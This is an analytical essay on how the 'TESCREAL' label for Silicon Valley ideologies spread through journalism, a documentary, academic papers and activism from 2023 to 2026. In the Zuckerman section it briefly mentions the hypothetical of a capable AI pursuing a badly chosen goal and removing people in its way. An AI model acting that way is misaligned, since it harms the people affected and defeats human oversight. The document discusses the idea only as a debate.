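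He is less reliable on the individual ideologies in the acronym. Like Troy, he takes cosmism to be the Russian philosophy of Fyodorov. He finds hopes such as immortality and the settlement of space in both Fyodorov and science fiction, but two groups could easily have arrived at these separately. He also writes that effective altruism and longtermism both discount present suffering for the sake of a better life centuries from now. This is wrong about the many effective altruists who pay for malaria nets. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not appear in the essay. Of the five men who do, Musk comes closest to the last letters of the acronym, since in 2022 he called MacAskill's book on longtermism a close match for his own philosophy.

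Stross reports no objections. The essay is an opinion piece and carries the magazine's usual note that the views are the author's own, so Brennan's word "endorsement" fits Stross better than Scientific American. But the essay did bring the label to people who had no reason to follow arguments about AI. In a speech on the same theme, Stross had called TESCREAL a "political ideology common among silicon valley billionaires of a certain age". The blogger who shared this in *…ever wonder why the 21st century* had never read his novels and found his account of the movement cynical but "not inaccurate".

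The fullest reply came from the economics blogger Noah Smith, who points out in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* that Stross's two arguments conflict. The first is that billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for road maps. The second is that Gernsback and Campbell had bad politics and passed them on, which would mean the billionaires understood their reading correctly. Against the first, Smith finds that hardly any of the billionaires' listed projects come from cautionary tales, since novelists usually present Mars colonies, orbital habitats and longer lives as good things. He also doubts that science fiction gave the billionaires their politics. Anyone who reads widely in the genre will meet Ursula K. Le Guin and Iain M. Banks as well as Robert Heinlein, so a billionaire who finishes with a faith in billionaires probably had it before reading them.

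That is a good answer to Stross's history of science fiction, but Smith barely addresses the TESCREAL critique. He quotes the passage about Gebru and Torres without discussing it. He comes closest to addressing the critique when he discusses Tyler Austin Harper, a scholar of science fiction who had made a similar attack. Smith finds it strange that Harper criticises effective altruists and others who worry about existential risk while sharing many of their worries about AI.

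James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied on 6 January 2024 under the headline "Billionaires Dreaming Of a Sci-Fi Future Is a Good Thing". He defended the men Stross had named, arguing that they had done a great deal to advance society. He had already written, in his introduction to *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, that he had yet to find a word in Andreessen's manifesto that he disagreed with.

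Pethokoukis's defence shows how far the dispute had moved in half a year. Hughes, Sennesh and later Brennan argued over whether the seven movements belong together, whereas he argued over whether rich technologists are good for the world. A reader could agree with him about rockets and still think longtermism is a dangerous doctrine, and someone who dislikes Musk's politics has learned nothing from them about how likely AI is to kill everyone.

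### Zuckerman in Prospect

The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman used the TESCREAL label to explain the fight over Altman to readers who might otherwise find it "esoteric, if not entirely insane". His column, "Two warring visions of AI", appeared in the British monthly Prospect on 16 January 2024. He wrote that doomers on OpenAI's board thought AI could destroy humanity, while accelerationists thought delay would cost lives. Like Gebru and Torres, he treated both views as parts of one "TESCREAL complex of ideas". He also wrote that Andreessen had embraced the word "TESCREAList", but did not ask whether Andreessen meant it.

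Zuckerman writes that Gebru and Torres coined the term to criticise ideas they see as deeply problematic, and that he uses it "in the same spirit". But his criticism is much gentler than theirs. He grants that both camps sincerely believe they are acting for countless future people, and he never uses the word "eugenics" in the column. He faults them for overconfidence, citing international development, where planners have often failed by carrying a solution from one place to another. People know even less about the needs of someone living in a thousand years than about those of a stranger on another continent.

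He quotes Andreessen's manifesto but none of the doomers, and reports no objection to grouping the two camps together. His account of the doomers' fears would also have puzzled many of them. He writes that they fear an AI might eliminate humanity to gain power or prevent environmental damage, but the more usual worry is that a very capable system will pursue a badly chosen goal and remove people who are in the way.

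The last third of the column, on training data, has the most evidence. In April 2023 the Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI analysed text from 15 million websites that companies had used to train language models. Patents, Wikipedia and English-language newspapers were among the largest sources, and Zuckerman worries that models will inherit their neglect of poor countries and of women. He thinks this deserves more attention than the distant danger of killer AI, which is a mild form of the distraction argument. He does not show that TESCREAL ideas caused the problem, and American and British text dominates the web regardless of what anyone at OpenAI believes about posthumans.

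The Berkman Klein Center (2024) at Harvard, where Zuckerman was a faculty associate, recommended the column to its readers as a piece about a power struggle between doomers and accelerationists. Its short notice did not use the acronym TESCREAL. Much of Programmable Mutter's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay republished from The Economist, also does without it. The piece describes "warring cults" that have built their ideas of the future around a thirty-year-old essay on the singularity by the novelist Vernor Vinge. The piece also counts 113 occurrences of "we believe" in Andreessen's manifesto and compares the manifesto to the Nicene creed. Writers could evidently describe AI's optimists and pessimists as sharing a faith without using the acronym.

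### From AI to Donald Trump

During 2024, journalists increasingly used the label for a political alliance. In February, Gil Duran wrote in The New Republic about technology investors who wanted a right-wing San Francisco, and listed "TESCREAL" with "authoritarian technocracy" and "techno-optimism" as names people were trying out for the industry's new ideology. In early August, the French satirical weekly Charlie Hebdo wrote that TESCREAL was spreading among Silicon Valley's elites and counted Altman among its supporters. Five days later, The Hollywood Reporter connected TESCREAL with Thiel and other executives who backed Trump's campaign and wanted to get rid of regulators.

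Gebru and Torres said that Trump's campaign and then his second presidency supported TESCREAL ideals, chiefly because he worked so closely with Musk. On 28 January 2025, eight days after the inauguration, the Canadian broadcaster CBC published a piece on the "dangerous" promise of a techno-utopian future.

The socialist magazine Tribune (2025) followed in July with a guide to what "the real life titans of tech" believe, drawing on Torres. It opened with *Mountainhead*, a television satire about billionaires, and its slang, such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes catastrophe. That slang comes from the AI safety debate, but Tribune used it to introduce the industry's owners. In November, Jacobin (2025), also a socialist magazine, applied the TESCREAL label to Musk, Thiel and Altman, and reported Torres's argument that many of Silicon Valley's leaders want digital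 beings to replace biological humans.

Both the criticism and its targets had changed. In the spring of 2023 critics mostly complained that technology leaders talked too much about human extinction, but by late 2025 they complained that those leaders would welcome it. Torres's Salon article draws distinctions that can reconcile the two complaints, since a person may dread an AI that leaves no worthy successors and still look forward to one that does. A reader who knew only the later complaint would have had trouble seeing why the list included an organisation that campaigns to prevent extinction.

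This change was one of emphasis and was never complete. Ahuja had named Musk and Thiel in May 2023, and Troy had already described a turn to the right, while The Guardian investigated the rationalists' own events as late as June 2024. It reported that administrators of the bankrupt FTX were trying to recover about $5 million, which they alleged had helped a non-profit buy a hotel. The hotel had since been used for rationalist, longtermist and effective altruist conferences, one of which a self-described "liberal eugenicist" had attended. The following month, Will Douglas Heaven's long MIT Technology Review article "What is AI?" discussed the label as part of the argument over existential risk. The writer Danyl McLauchlan reported on Radio New Zealand an objection that most of the press had left out. He said that some people in these groups do want to engineer superhumans, but that effective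 altruists who mainly want to help the poor are astounded to find themselves described as part of a malevolent eugenics conspiracy.

Still, the new emphasis made the acronym less accurate. There is a fair case that Musk and Thiel hold transhumanist views, but their support for Trump is much harder to connect with effective altruism or the rationalist community. Many safety advocates want the regulation that Trump's allies in the industry oppose. Hanania's "Tech Right" describes the alliance better because it names what the members have in common.

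The growing number of articles is also weaker evidence of acceptance than it looks, because several publications turned to the same expert. Torres was the guide in Tribune, the authority in Jacobin and a guest on The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley's Scary New Religion*, a podcast that presents TESCREAL as a set of quasi-religious faiths shaping technology policy. Editors were interested in the subject, but they had not each examined the bundle claim and found it sound.

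Adam Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever* covers nearly the same ground. According to Naked Capitalism's *A Skeptical Look at Grand Designs for the Future* (2025), Becker criticises Musk, Andreessen, Bezos, Altman, Bostrom and Kurzweil, and attacks their plans for space, AI, endless growth and the defeat of death. Unlike most articles about TESCREAL, he also argues that some of these plans will not work. On Mars, for instance, the radiation is too high, the gravity is too low and there is no air. Such objections don't depend on the planners' ideology or the origins of their ideas.

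### The attack on Altman's home and the "secular religion"

Religious comparisons had been part of the critique from the beginning, and on 6 May 2026 Religion News Service published a feature by religion reporter Hayden Royster that examined them. A few weeks earlier, a man had thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's San Francisco home before sunrise. Nobody was hurt, and police soon arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's offices, where he was allegedly threatening to kill everyone inside. Prosecutors charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. His parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. He had also written online about his fear of human extinction, called himself an "AI safetyist" and named Yudkowsky as an influence.

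Yudkowsky condemned the violence, insisting that "only law can prevent extinction", and partly blamed the accelerationists. Andreessen and others blamed Yudkowsky's side. Royster turned to Torres to explain why the two camps hate each other so much, and the feature became an introduction to all seven ideologies.

Torres grew up in an evangelical church, left it, and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Torres now identifies as an "ardent apostate" from transhumanism too, and compares the singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up from the earth.

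Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard who discusses TESCREAL in his book *Tech Agnostic*, made the same comparison from outside the movement. He told Royster that TESCREAL is now a more influential religion than most others. He likens the doomers and accelerationists to denominations, each so sure of its view of AI that it thinks almost anything justified. His point about conduct is the more useful half of the comparison, because a movement whose members think the whole future depends on them may well excuse a great deal, whether or not its picture of paradise resembles the Christian one.

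The resemblance in doctrine proves less. Many secular predictions, including those of climate scientists, describe a disaster and a way to avoid it, and comparing them with the Book of Revelation doesn't show whether they are true. Evidence can settle whether machines will outdo people at most intellectual work. A petrol bomb thrown by one troubled man is not good evidence for the religious reading either, and Royster does not use it that way.

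The feature better supports another of the critique's claims, that these beliefs helped start the AGI race. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and called him critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Torres describes Anthropic as "essentially an EA company". Many of its founders had ties to effective altruism, as did early backers such as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025. This evidence of influence and funding bears on the companies' origins much more directly than theological parallels do.

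Royster's feature is also the only one of these to give critics of the label much space. Royster quotes Lazar, the philosopher who finds the label polemical, and Brennan, who speaks for the people it covers. Brennan also raises a new objection, to Torres calling Yudkowsky "pro-extinction", and says that few people Brennan has met are as "profoundly anti-death" as he is.

This disagreement depends on an old philosophical question about what it takes for a person to survive. Suppose everyone uploaded their minds to computers and the last human bodies died. If an upload with someone's memories, personality and preferences is still that person, nobody has died and humanity has only changed its form, but if the upload is a copy, everyone is dead. Torres thinks it is a copy and so calls the plan extinction. Brennan says Torres is entitled to believe an upload would not be Brennan, but objects to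 the vitriol and condescension. On this point, "pro-extinction" depends on a disputed theory of personal identity, but a newspaper reader would naturally take it to mean that Yudkowsky wants people to die.

Brennan also describes parties in the San Francisco Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. Some of Brennan's friends work at Anthropic, and others consider Anthropic part of the problem. The anecdote supports both sides of the argument, since these people belong to one social world, as Torres says, but disagree about whether their friends' work will kill everyone.

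A later podcast about the feature, Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom*, was advertised as an account of the "strange theological language" around AI. Its announcement mentions accelerationists, doomers and transhumanism, but not TESCREAL.

### *Ghost in the Machine*

Royster lists Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine* among recent works that cover TESCREAL, but few people who wrote about the film used the term. It does not appear in the broadcaster's press release, Veatch's interviews about the film with two documentary magazines, or the reviews in Ms. Magazine, TheWrap, Engadget and POV Magazine. These pieces cover eugenics, and several also cover "techno-fascism".

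The film premiered at the Sundance festival on 26 January 2026. According to Kinema's *Inside the "Ghost in the Machine" Release* (2026), it reached art-house cinemas and $20 online rental in March, then opened widely in British cinemas in June. American public television showed it on 14 September, according to ITVS's *“Ghost in the Machine,” A Gripping and Urgently Relevant Investigative Documentary* (2026). The broadcast gave the argument a much larger potential audience than any column had.

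Veatch told anlen and Cizek, in *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in ‘Ghost in the Machine’*, that she came to the subject by accident, when a friend signed her up for a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Sora produced racial stereotypes and showed women wearing less with each attempt at an innocent scene. After she raised this, OpenAI eventually referred her to an outside diversity consultant. She began reading research papers and calling their authors. She paid for most of the film herself and made it from nearly forty video interviews.

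Her history of eugenics differs from Gebru and Torres's in that it goes through statistics and computer hardware. Adams (2026), in *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*, describes the main steps. Karl Pearson and other eugenicists developed statistical models on which machine learning still relies. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor who brought the silicon business to the valley, proposed on television to pay people to be sterilised. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s as a phrase for potential funders. Engadget's *Sundance doc 'Ghost in the Machine' draws a damning line* adds only that Shockley's thinking "could have had an influence" on McCarthy, which is weak support for an important step in the argument.

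None of this requires transhumanism. The film's genealogy is also far broader than the paper's, since medical trials and opinion polls depend on Pearson's statistics too. POV Magazine's *Ghost in the Machine Review* (2026) makes the more general point that a technique's ugly origins do not doom everything people do with it.

Veatch shares the critics' view of AI's optimists and pessimists. She told Filmmaker Magazine in *We Will Be Passing Out Little NOT AI Buttons to Our Audiences* that "doomers" and "boomers" are two sides of the same coin, because both "laughably" accept that superintelligence exists or that AI will inevitably replace people. Goldsmiths' *AI’s deep political project revealed in new documentary*, the university's account of a screening, says the film places "AI safety gurus" in the eugenic lineage beside founders and billionaire funders. The critique therefore still included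 safety advocates, even in a film that reviewers received as an attack on Musk.

Veatch agreed with her interviewer that the existential crisis is manufactured, but Torres told Royster a few months later that even the best outcome of the AGI race would eliminate humanity. The proposed remedies also differ. Gebru and Torres recommend building AI systems for defined tasks, while the philosopher Jonathan Flowers ends the film by advising people to ask why anything needs AI and to refuse it if there is no answer.

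Nobody from the industry answers the charges in the film. Veatch said she "wouldn't trust a story that featured their voices", which already fill the newspapers. Reviewers disagreed about how much this matters. TheWrap's *‘Ghost in the Machine’ Review* (2026) called the film essential and said only self-serving AI evangelists would deny its rigour. Ms. Magazine's *The Masculinist and Eugenicist Origins of AI Are Writ Large* (2026) said it should be required viewing for anyone who casually asks ChatGPT to write their emails. Engadget's critic acknowledged that a film that omits AI's benefits might look like a hit job, but thought the industry could withstand it. POV complained that the film repeatedly makes tenuous claims "without even the semblance of counterargument".

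Other objections were about the film-making. Veatch illustrates some interviews with labelled AI-generated images, which In Review Online (2026) found weak in a film that urges others to resist the technology. InSession Film (2026) headlined its review *‘Ghost in the Machine’ is Already Behind the Times*.

At the premiere, Becker, one of the interviewees, took up the question Troy had raised in 2023. He said journalists kept asking why Silicon Valley had moved from the left to Trump, but the ethos of its billionaires "has never really been on the left". If he is right, critics were mostly still writing about the same people and had been late to notice those people's politics. That may be true of Thiel, but it does not apply to the many people in effective altruism and AI safety who never supported Trump and whom the acronym still covers.

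While promoting the film, Veatch said that Trump voters who saw it had their "hearts changed" by it, but she gave no figures. When the film reached television in September, PBS Wisconsin's host introduced it with a definition of eugenics that he said had come from an AI.

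## How academic papers use and dispute the label

Gebru and Torres's paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", appeared in April 2024 in *First Monday*, a free, peer-reviewed online journal about the internet. By then, academics had begun to use the acronym in print.

### The paper and its method

First Monday published the paper on 14 April 2024 in a special issue, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, guest-edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Gebru and Torres had submitted it more than a year earlier, a common wait in the humanities and social sciences.

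Burrell and Metcalf (2024), the editors, argue in *Introduction for the special issue* that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Gebru had reason to agree, since her time at Google ended in a dispute over a paper. But the TESCREAL paper is a history of ideas, which would have been an odd submission to a computer science conference, so its publication elsewhere is not evidence of suppression.

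As evidence, Gebru and Torres trace the movements' ideas back to Galton, quote books, manifestos and mailing lists, and map people and money. Globaia based the affiliations in its web guide on a table in their paper.

Of the three kinds of evidence, the history is relevant to the eugenics claim, the quotations to whether the old attitudes survive, and the affiliations to the bundle claim and the founding of the AI companies. The affiliations are good evidence about leaders such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who each belonged to several of the movements. But they cannot show what a typical effective altruist believes, because Gebru and Torres chose people they already considered central. A fairer way to test overlap would be to survey a random sample of people at, say, an effective altruism conference and count how many are transhumanists.

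It is also easy to read too much into affiliations, as the paper's own publication shows. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) introduces Burrell as an affiliate of Data & Society, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, and Metcalf as one of its programme directors. By 2026 Torres was an affiliate scholar there too. A map of affiliations would therefore link Torres, one of the paper's authors, to both of its editors, but that link would be very weak evidence of how they had handled the paper in 2024. The same caution applies to shared offices and conference appearances among longtermists. The donations to OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence because they show what one party gave the other.

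In another paper in the special issue, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied AI safety more directly, looking at the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They found that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one with its own ways of producing knowledge. This finding supports a narrower version of the bundle claim, limited to the last letters of the acronym, and doesn't depend on any view about eugenics.

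### Borrowing the acronym

Some of the earliest academic uses of the label came from fields far from AI. In December 2023, four months before the *First Monday* paper, Neşe Devenot published "TESCREAL Hallucinations", an article about psychedelic drugs. Devenot applies the label to "global financial and tech elites" who promote psychedelics as treatments for mental illness, and argues that they want to make money and that their efforts will increase inequality.

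This changes the theory considerably. Torres argues that the profit motive cannot explain why anyone set out to build AGI, and offers the seven ideologies as the explanation. If investors promote psychedelics for profit, the profit motive is explanation enough. The acronym would add something only if transhumanism or longtermism gave them a reason that an ordinary drug company lacks.

The philosopher Yogi Hale Hendlin used the term in the journal *Biosemiotics* on 1 April 2024, in a review of Michael Marder's book *Dump Philosophy*. He complained that TESCREALists ignore the human causes of social problems and over-engineer the solutions. People have long said this about technologists, and it would apply equally to city planners unfamiliar with Extropianism.

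Two other works from 2024 are closer to the original subject. In the journal *AI and Ethics*, Gina Helfrich argued that people should reject the term "frontier AI", which companies and governments use for the most capable models, partly because "frontier" recalls colonial conquest. TESCREAL is part of the background to her argument. Alexander Thomas discusses the acronym in a chapter on "systemic dehumanization" in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*. His book is about transhumanism under advanced capitalism, so transhumanism is much more relevant to it than the other six ideologies in the acronym.

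### TESCREAL as a framework

*The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026), published in tripleC, a journal of critical communication research, devotes a whole section to the acronym. Boucher and McAvan ask why right-wing libertarian billionaires love the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, a socialist. Bezos has called Banks a personal favourite, Zuckerberg chose one of the novels for his public reading list, and Musk registered his family office under the title of another. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also admire the series.

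A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as left-wing futurism and saw in them a society free of hierarchy. Boucher and McAvan instead point to that society's secret service, Special Circumstances, in which superintelligent machines do evil for the sake of good. They think this appeals to people who expect AI to cause great upheaval before it brings abundance.

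They use TESCREAL to explain why such people would accept the upheaval, and present it as the latest form of the "Californian Ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's 1996 name for the dot-com industry's mixture of bohemian culture, faith in technology and free-market politics. They picture TESCREAL as the stem of a letter Y. One branch is egalitarian, and the other is neoreactionary, meaning that its supporters want to replace democracy with rule by someone like a monarch or a chief executive.

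Boucher and McAvan's Y is a possible answer to Hughes and Sennesh's objection that the seven movements have progressive wings with incompatible politics, since people on opposite branches could still share the stem. But Boucher and McAvan do not show that people do share it. They build on Gebru and Torres's description, which they find compelling.

They also alter it by treating the combination of effective altruism and longtermism as the "true core" of TESCREAL, while Torres told Religion News Service that the core is transhumanism. An effective altruist who works on preventing pandemics for the sake of future generations, but has no wish for posthumans, is central to the bundle on the first account and may not belong to it at all on the second.

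The meaning of the R also varies. Boucher and McAvan explain rationalism as Enlightenment philosophy turned towards the singularity, whereas Gebru and Torres mean the community around LessWrong. Troy and Stross had made a similar mistake about cosmism. Boucher and McAvan get cosmism right, quoting Gebru and Torres's definition of cosmists as transhumanists who think less about what humanity could become than about how posthumans could transform the universe. That definition makes cosmism a kind of transhumanism, so the T and the C overlap regardless of their history.

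Their main evidence that TESCREAL is dangerous is a calculation:

1. Take Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ future digital lives, and count each as one unit of value.
2. About 10¹⁰ people will be alive around the middle of this century.
3. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1/10⁴⁸, the share of all value that those people represent.
4. To picture this, imagine as many Earths as there are grains of sand on this one, each with full oceans. Everyone alive would count for about one drop of all that water.

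They do the same for the 10⁴³ human lives in Bostrom's future, which are 1/10¹⁵ as many as the digital lives, and conclude that the ideology has "genocidal implications".

The division is correct, but the conclusion needs several more premises. Value would have to add up across lives without limit, people who may never exist would have to count as much as people who do, and a large enough total would have to override anyone's rights. Longtermists disagree about all three. Boucher and McAvan pass over those disagreements by treating effective altruism as act consequentialism, the theory that the right act is whichever has the best consequences. They also do not discuss the habit of abandoning such arguments when the conclusions become monstrous, which Brennan had described two years earlier. Critics can fairly call this a weak safeguard, but it means that a calculation alone does not show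 what these people would do.

Boucher and McAvan's argument about Banks is better supported, since it uses what the billionaires have said about his books. It is also more cautious than Stross's. They think the novels give the industry a ready-made way to describe and justify its plans, not that the industry is trying to turn the novels into fact.

Scholars can use the framework without dismissing AGI as hype. Boucher and McAvan consider it absurd to think that chatbots are about to reach "true" AGI. But they expect companies to adopt a narrower definition, and they call predictions that current methods will meet it between 2027 and 2032 "highly credible".

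In a study of conference papers, Silva uses the TESCREAL framework to explain AI safety research. The study draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought presents one kind of person, whom she called Man, as if he were all of humanity. Silva argues that TESCREAL utopias are similarly presented as liberating everyone but leave out Black and other marginalised people.

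Gebru and Torres's paper is mainly about the pursuit of AGI, but Silva presents it as an account of the roots of the AI safety movement. The difference matters because some safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, want to stop that pursuit. Silva answers that fear of an apocalypse has not stopped members of the TESCREAL bundle from developing AGI, apart from some temporary calls for a halt, and instead drives them to develop it first. This describes the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic well, but not Yudkowsky.

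Silva's count of papers cannot establish whether the safety field inherited eugenic attitudes. Safety papers might neglect social harms for that reason, or just because engineers mostly write about engineering.

### Citing the paper without the label

Some scholars cite the *First Monday* paper without using its main idea. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) cites it only on the disputed meaning of AGI and on Musk and Thiel's early investment in OpenAI. He never uses the acronym or relies on the paper's arguments about seven movements or eugenics. A citation index would still count him alongside Boucher and McAvan, so citation counts are a poor measure of how many scholars accept the critique.

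His own theory partly competes with it. Ordinary hype about a new product rises quickly, then collapses if the product disappoints. In what he calls deep hype, the promise is so large, vague and distant that nobody can show it has failed, and money keeps coming in. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that help sustain deep hype about AGI. For example, researchers don't agree on a definition, and forecasts of its arrival keep changing. Its economic value is also unclear, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that AGI would be achieved when it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. Despite these uncertainties, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025.

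Gebru and Torres ask why anyone began to pursue AGI, while Belsunces Gonçalves mainly explains why investors keep funding it. Both explanations could be true. He notes that OpenAI began as a non-profit that did not at first prioritize revenue, which fits Torres's view that profit was not the original motive.

His theory is weaker when the promises come with dates. He quotes DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, who in 2011 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who in 2025 said that it would begin to happen in 2030. Nobody could check those forecasts when they were made, but the wait to check them is not indefinite. He also gets the order of events in 2023 wrong, placing the March pause letter six days after Altman's Senate testimony in May.

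He leaves out the acronym but still lumps different people together. He writes of a single "cyberlibertarian and longtermist" programme that treats regulation as obsolete. Cyberlibertarians want governments to keep out of technology, but many longtermists have asked governments to intervene. He also reads a longtermist obligation into Andreessen's manifesto, although the manifesto names existential risk as an enemy.

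### Other names for the same people

Several scholars have coined their own names for a group that includes both AI's enthusiasts and its alarmists. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) calls these people "transformationalists" and says they disagree publicly about when AGI will come, how people will build it, and whether it will be good or bad, but all believe that it is approaching and urgent. Gebru and Torres make much the same observation about doomers and accelerationists.

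The newer term is easier to apply, because its most obvious test is a single belief, and it carries no accusation. *Making AI Inevitable* begins its history with singularitarianism, only one of the seven movements, and explains that movement's rise partly by the exponential improvement observed in computer hardware. Someone impressed by that trend could expect AGI on the basis of evidence, good or bad, without relying on Galton's ideas.

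*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, names a belief instead of a group. The doctrine is that technology-driven change is inherently progressive and that technology solves problems better than anything else can. Effective accelerationism and transhumanism both express it. Longtermism has a "dual relationship" with it, since longtermists may criticise AI companies over existential risk or regard AGI as necessary for humanity's long-term future. This account fits the events of 2023 better than the claim that the TESCREAL ideologies form a single bundle, because it allows for longtermists on both sides of the argument about a pause.

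*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines how two essays promote AGI. One of them divides human history into named ages, with AGI as the next. This makes decisions by particular firms and investors look like the natural course of history, and anyone who objects seem to be resisting progress. Readers can check this interpretation against the essays without first deciding who influenced whom. But it explains how people argue for AGI, whereas Gebru and Torres want to explain how people came to want it.

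The comparison with religion is older than any of these names. "Apocalyptic AI", which Robert Geraci published in the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion* in 2008, discusses Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who both promised a paradise of intelligent machines. An essay from the Social Science Research Council on visions of a technological utopia cites Geraci's paper and adds that in such stories an upheaval has to come first, as in many religious accounts of the end of the world. Geraci was writing fifteen years before the acronym and before effective altruism had a name, so a scholar can accept the resemblance to religion without having an opinion about the TESCREAL bundle.

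### Lazar's criticism and Torres's reply

The philosopher Seth Lazar, who studies machine intelligence at the Australian National University, rejects the framework. In an email that Religion News Service quoted in May 2026, he called TESCREAL "highly polemical" and wrote that it leaves out many strands in the history of AI that do not fit its narrative. He blamed any lack of "serious intellectual engagement" with it on Gebru and Torres, who he said consistently use social media "to attack anyone who disagrees with them".

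Torres replied that the framework is "relatively new" and that people are using it with "growing frequency". Torres said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that there is good reason to be "a bit upset" about a movement Torres considers so dangerous, so often racist and so powerful.

Torres has a point about tone, because an angry paper can be accurate. But the reply depends on the movement being as bad as the paper describes, which is part of what critics dispute. The framework's growing use is also a weak answer to a complaint about engagement, since Boucher and McAvan use it extensively without testing it.

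The complaint about missing history is the most important of the three, and Torres's quoted reply does not address it. Lazar does not name the missing strands in the quoted remarks, but other scholars suggest some. *Making AI Inevitable* cites hardware trends, and Belsunces Gonçalves notes that democratic states funded much of the early research on AI. How serious the omissions are depends on what the paper is supposed to explain. If it is meant to show only that TESCREAL beliefs are one cause of the race to build AGI, Gebru and Torres can leave the rest of AI's history to others. But Torres made a much bigger claim in 2023, that little of what is happening in AI makes sense outside the framework, and defending it requires an answer to Lazar.

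His explanation for the lack of engagement is only partly convincing. He gives no examples in the article, but there is some independent evidence that academics found the subject risky. Bristow and colleagues, writing about the conflict between AI ethics and AI safety, withheld seven references, partly to protect individuals, and did not name the people who commented on their draft. But they describe hostility from both sides and do not blame Gebru or Torres for it.

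Scholars who agree with the critique rarely test it, probably because most of them are writing about something else, such as Banks or psychedelics, and want a short description of Silicon Valley. Fear of attack also cannot explain this, since they have nothing to fear from the critique's authors. Testing the description would be a large project in itself, requiring a historian to trace the ideas, a survey to find out who believes them, and a philosopher to judge whether their origin matters.

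Swoboda and colleagues tested the critique's distraction argument in 2025, but not its argument about ideology. Bristow and colleagues report the TESCREAL charge and the objections to it without deciding between them. They say that judging how far "corrupt ideologies" influence AI safety is outside their scope, though calling the ideologies "corrupt" already concedes a good deal to the critics. They note that Gebru and Torres themselves are uncertain how many AI developers hold these beliefs, and they call for research on which parts of safety work the ideologies have affected.

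To guide that research, they borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between concepts and conceptions. A concept, such as justice, is a general idea that nearly everyone accepts, while a conception is one particular account of it. They treat AI safety as a concept and the TESCREAL ideas as part of one conception of it, which includes a belief about AGI's place in human history. Someone could reject that belief and still want to know whether a model will help a terrorist make a weapon. The distinction is also compatible with the critics' argument, because a conception can influence which dangers researchers choose to study.

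Torres's entry on TESCREAL for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia was still forthcoming in May 2026. According to Religion News Service, it connects the bundle with all the leading AI companies. The entry suggests that an academic publisher considers the term established enough for readers to want to look it up. Torres is well placed to explain what Gebru and Torres meant by the term, but is hardly an independent judge of objections like Lazar's. Because Torres also co-wrote the *First Monday* paper, the entry is not independent support for it.

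## Campaign groups and AI legislation from 2024 to 2026

Early in 2025 Torres and the comedian Kate Willett started a podcast called *Dystopia Now*. When Tribune asked why, Torres answered, "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!", then admitted that this was "a bit too grandiose". When campaigners use the label, they are mostly explaining it to other people, and it has had little visible part in what they ask governments to do.

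### Teaching activists the word

The longest lesson was an interview with Torres in the summer of 2023 on Movement Memos, a podcast for organisers from the left-wing news site Truthout. The host, Kelly Hayes, asked listeners to learn what longtermism and TESCREAL are and to tell fellow organisers. She expected most people to be appalled once they understood. She also drew advice about recruitment from Torres's story of losing a Christian faith and finding transhumanism. Many people have a similar gap in their lives, she said, and if activists do not offer them company and purpose, something cultish will. The advice is sensible, but it does not depend on the TESCREAL critique and would suit a trade union just as well. Hayes did not ask anyone to support or oppose a law.

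She used Musk's purchase of Twitter to give activists a reason to care. Citing Troy, she said that Musk had bought it to weaken "woke" people, and that longtermism explains why he regards them as a threat to civilisation. But many rich men dislike left-wing politics without being longtermists.

Hayes also told listeners that AGI was about as close as a colony on Mars, and Torres called the TESCREAL bundle one of the most significant threats facing humanity. On this view, people who believe in the bundle are a greater danger than the technology. Three years of rapid progress in AI have made the Mars comparison hard to defend, and the groups that want to stop AGI assume it could be built soon.

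Torres used the interview to answer Hughes and Sennesh, whose article had come out a few weeks earlier. Torres said that a theory with this much evidence is not a conspiracy theory, but admitted forgetting the article's central argument. Torres was amused that Anders Sandberg had shared the article, since Sandberg is a transhumanist, a former Extropian and a longtermist with close links to Goertzel. Sandberg's biography is decent evidence of overlap among the movements' leading figures, but it isn't evidence about ordinary members, the people Hughes and Sennesh thought the label misdescribed.

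Torres had a better reply about the movements' progressive wings, which Torres's later article for sceptics leaves aside. Torres argued that progressives also supported eugenics in the twentieth century, and that progressive transhumanists have little influence today. Torres said the claim was only that the most powerful figures in these communities are TESCREALists. That claim is easier to defend than the 2024 paper's much broader use of the term.

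Other organisations ask less of their readers. The Center for Genetics and Society reposted the opening of Torres's Truthdig essay without adding a comment or request. The project page of Gebru's institute, DAIR, links to the paper, Torres's article on effective accelerationism and Zuckerman's column. An earlier version also included a 40-minute recording of Gebru's talk. Neither version has a petition for readers to sign or a bill for them to support.

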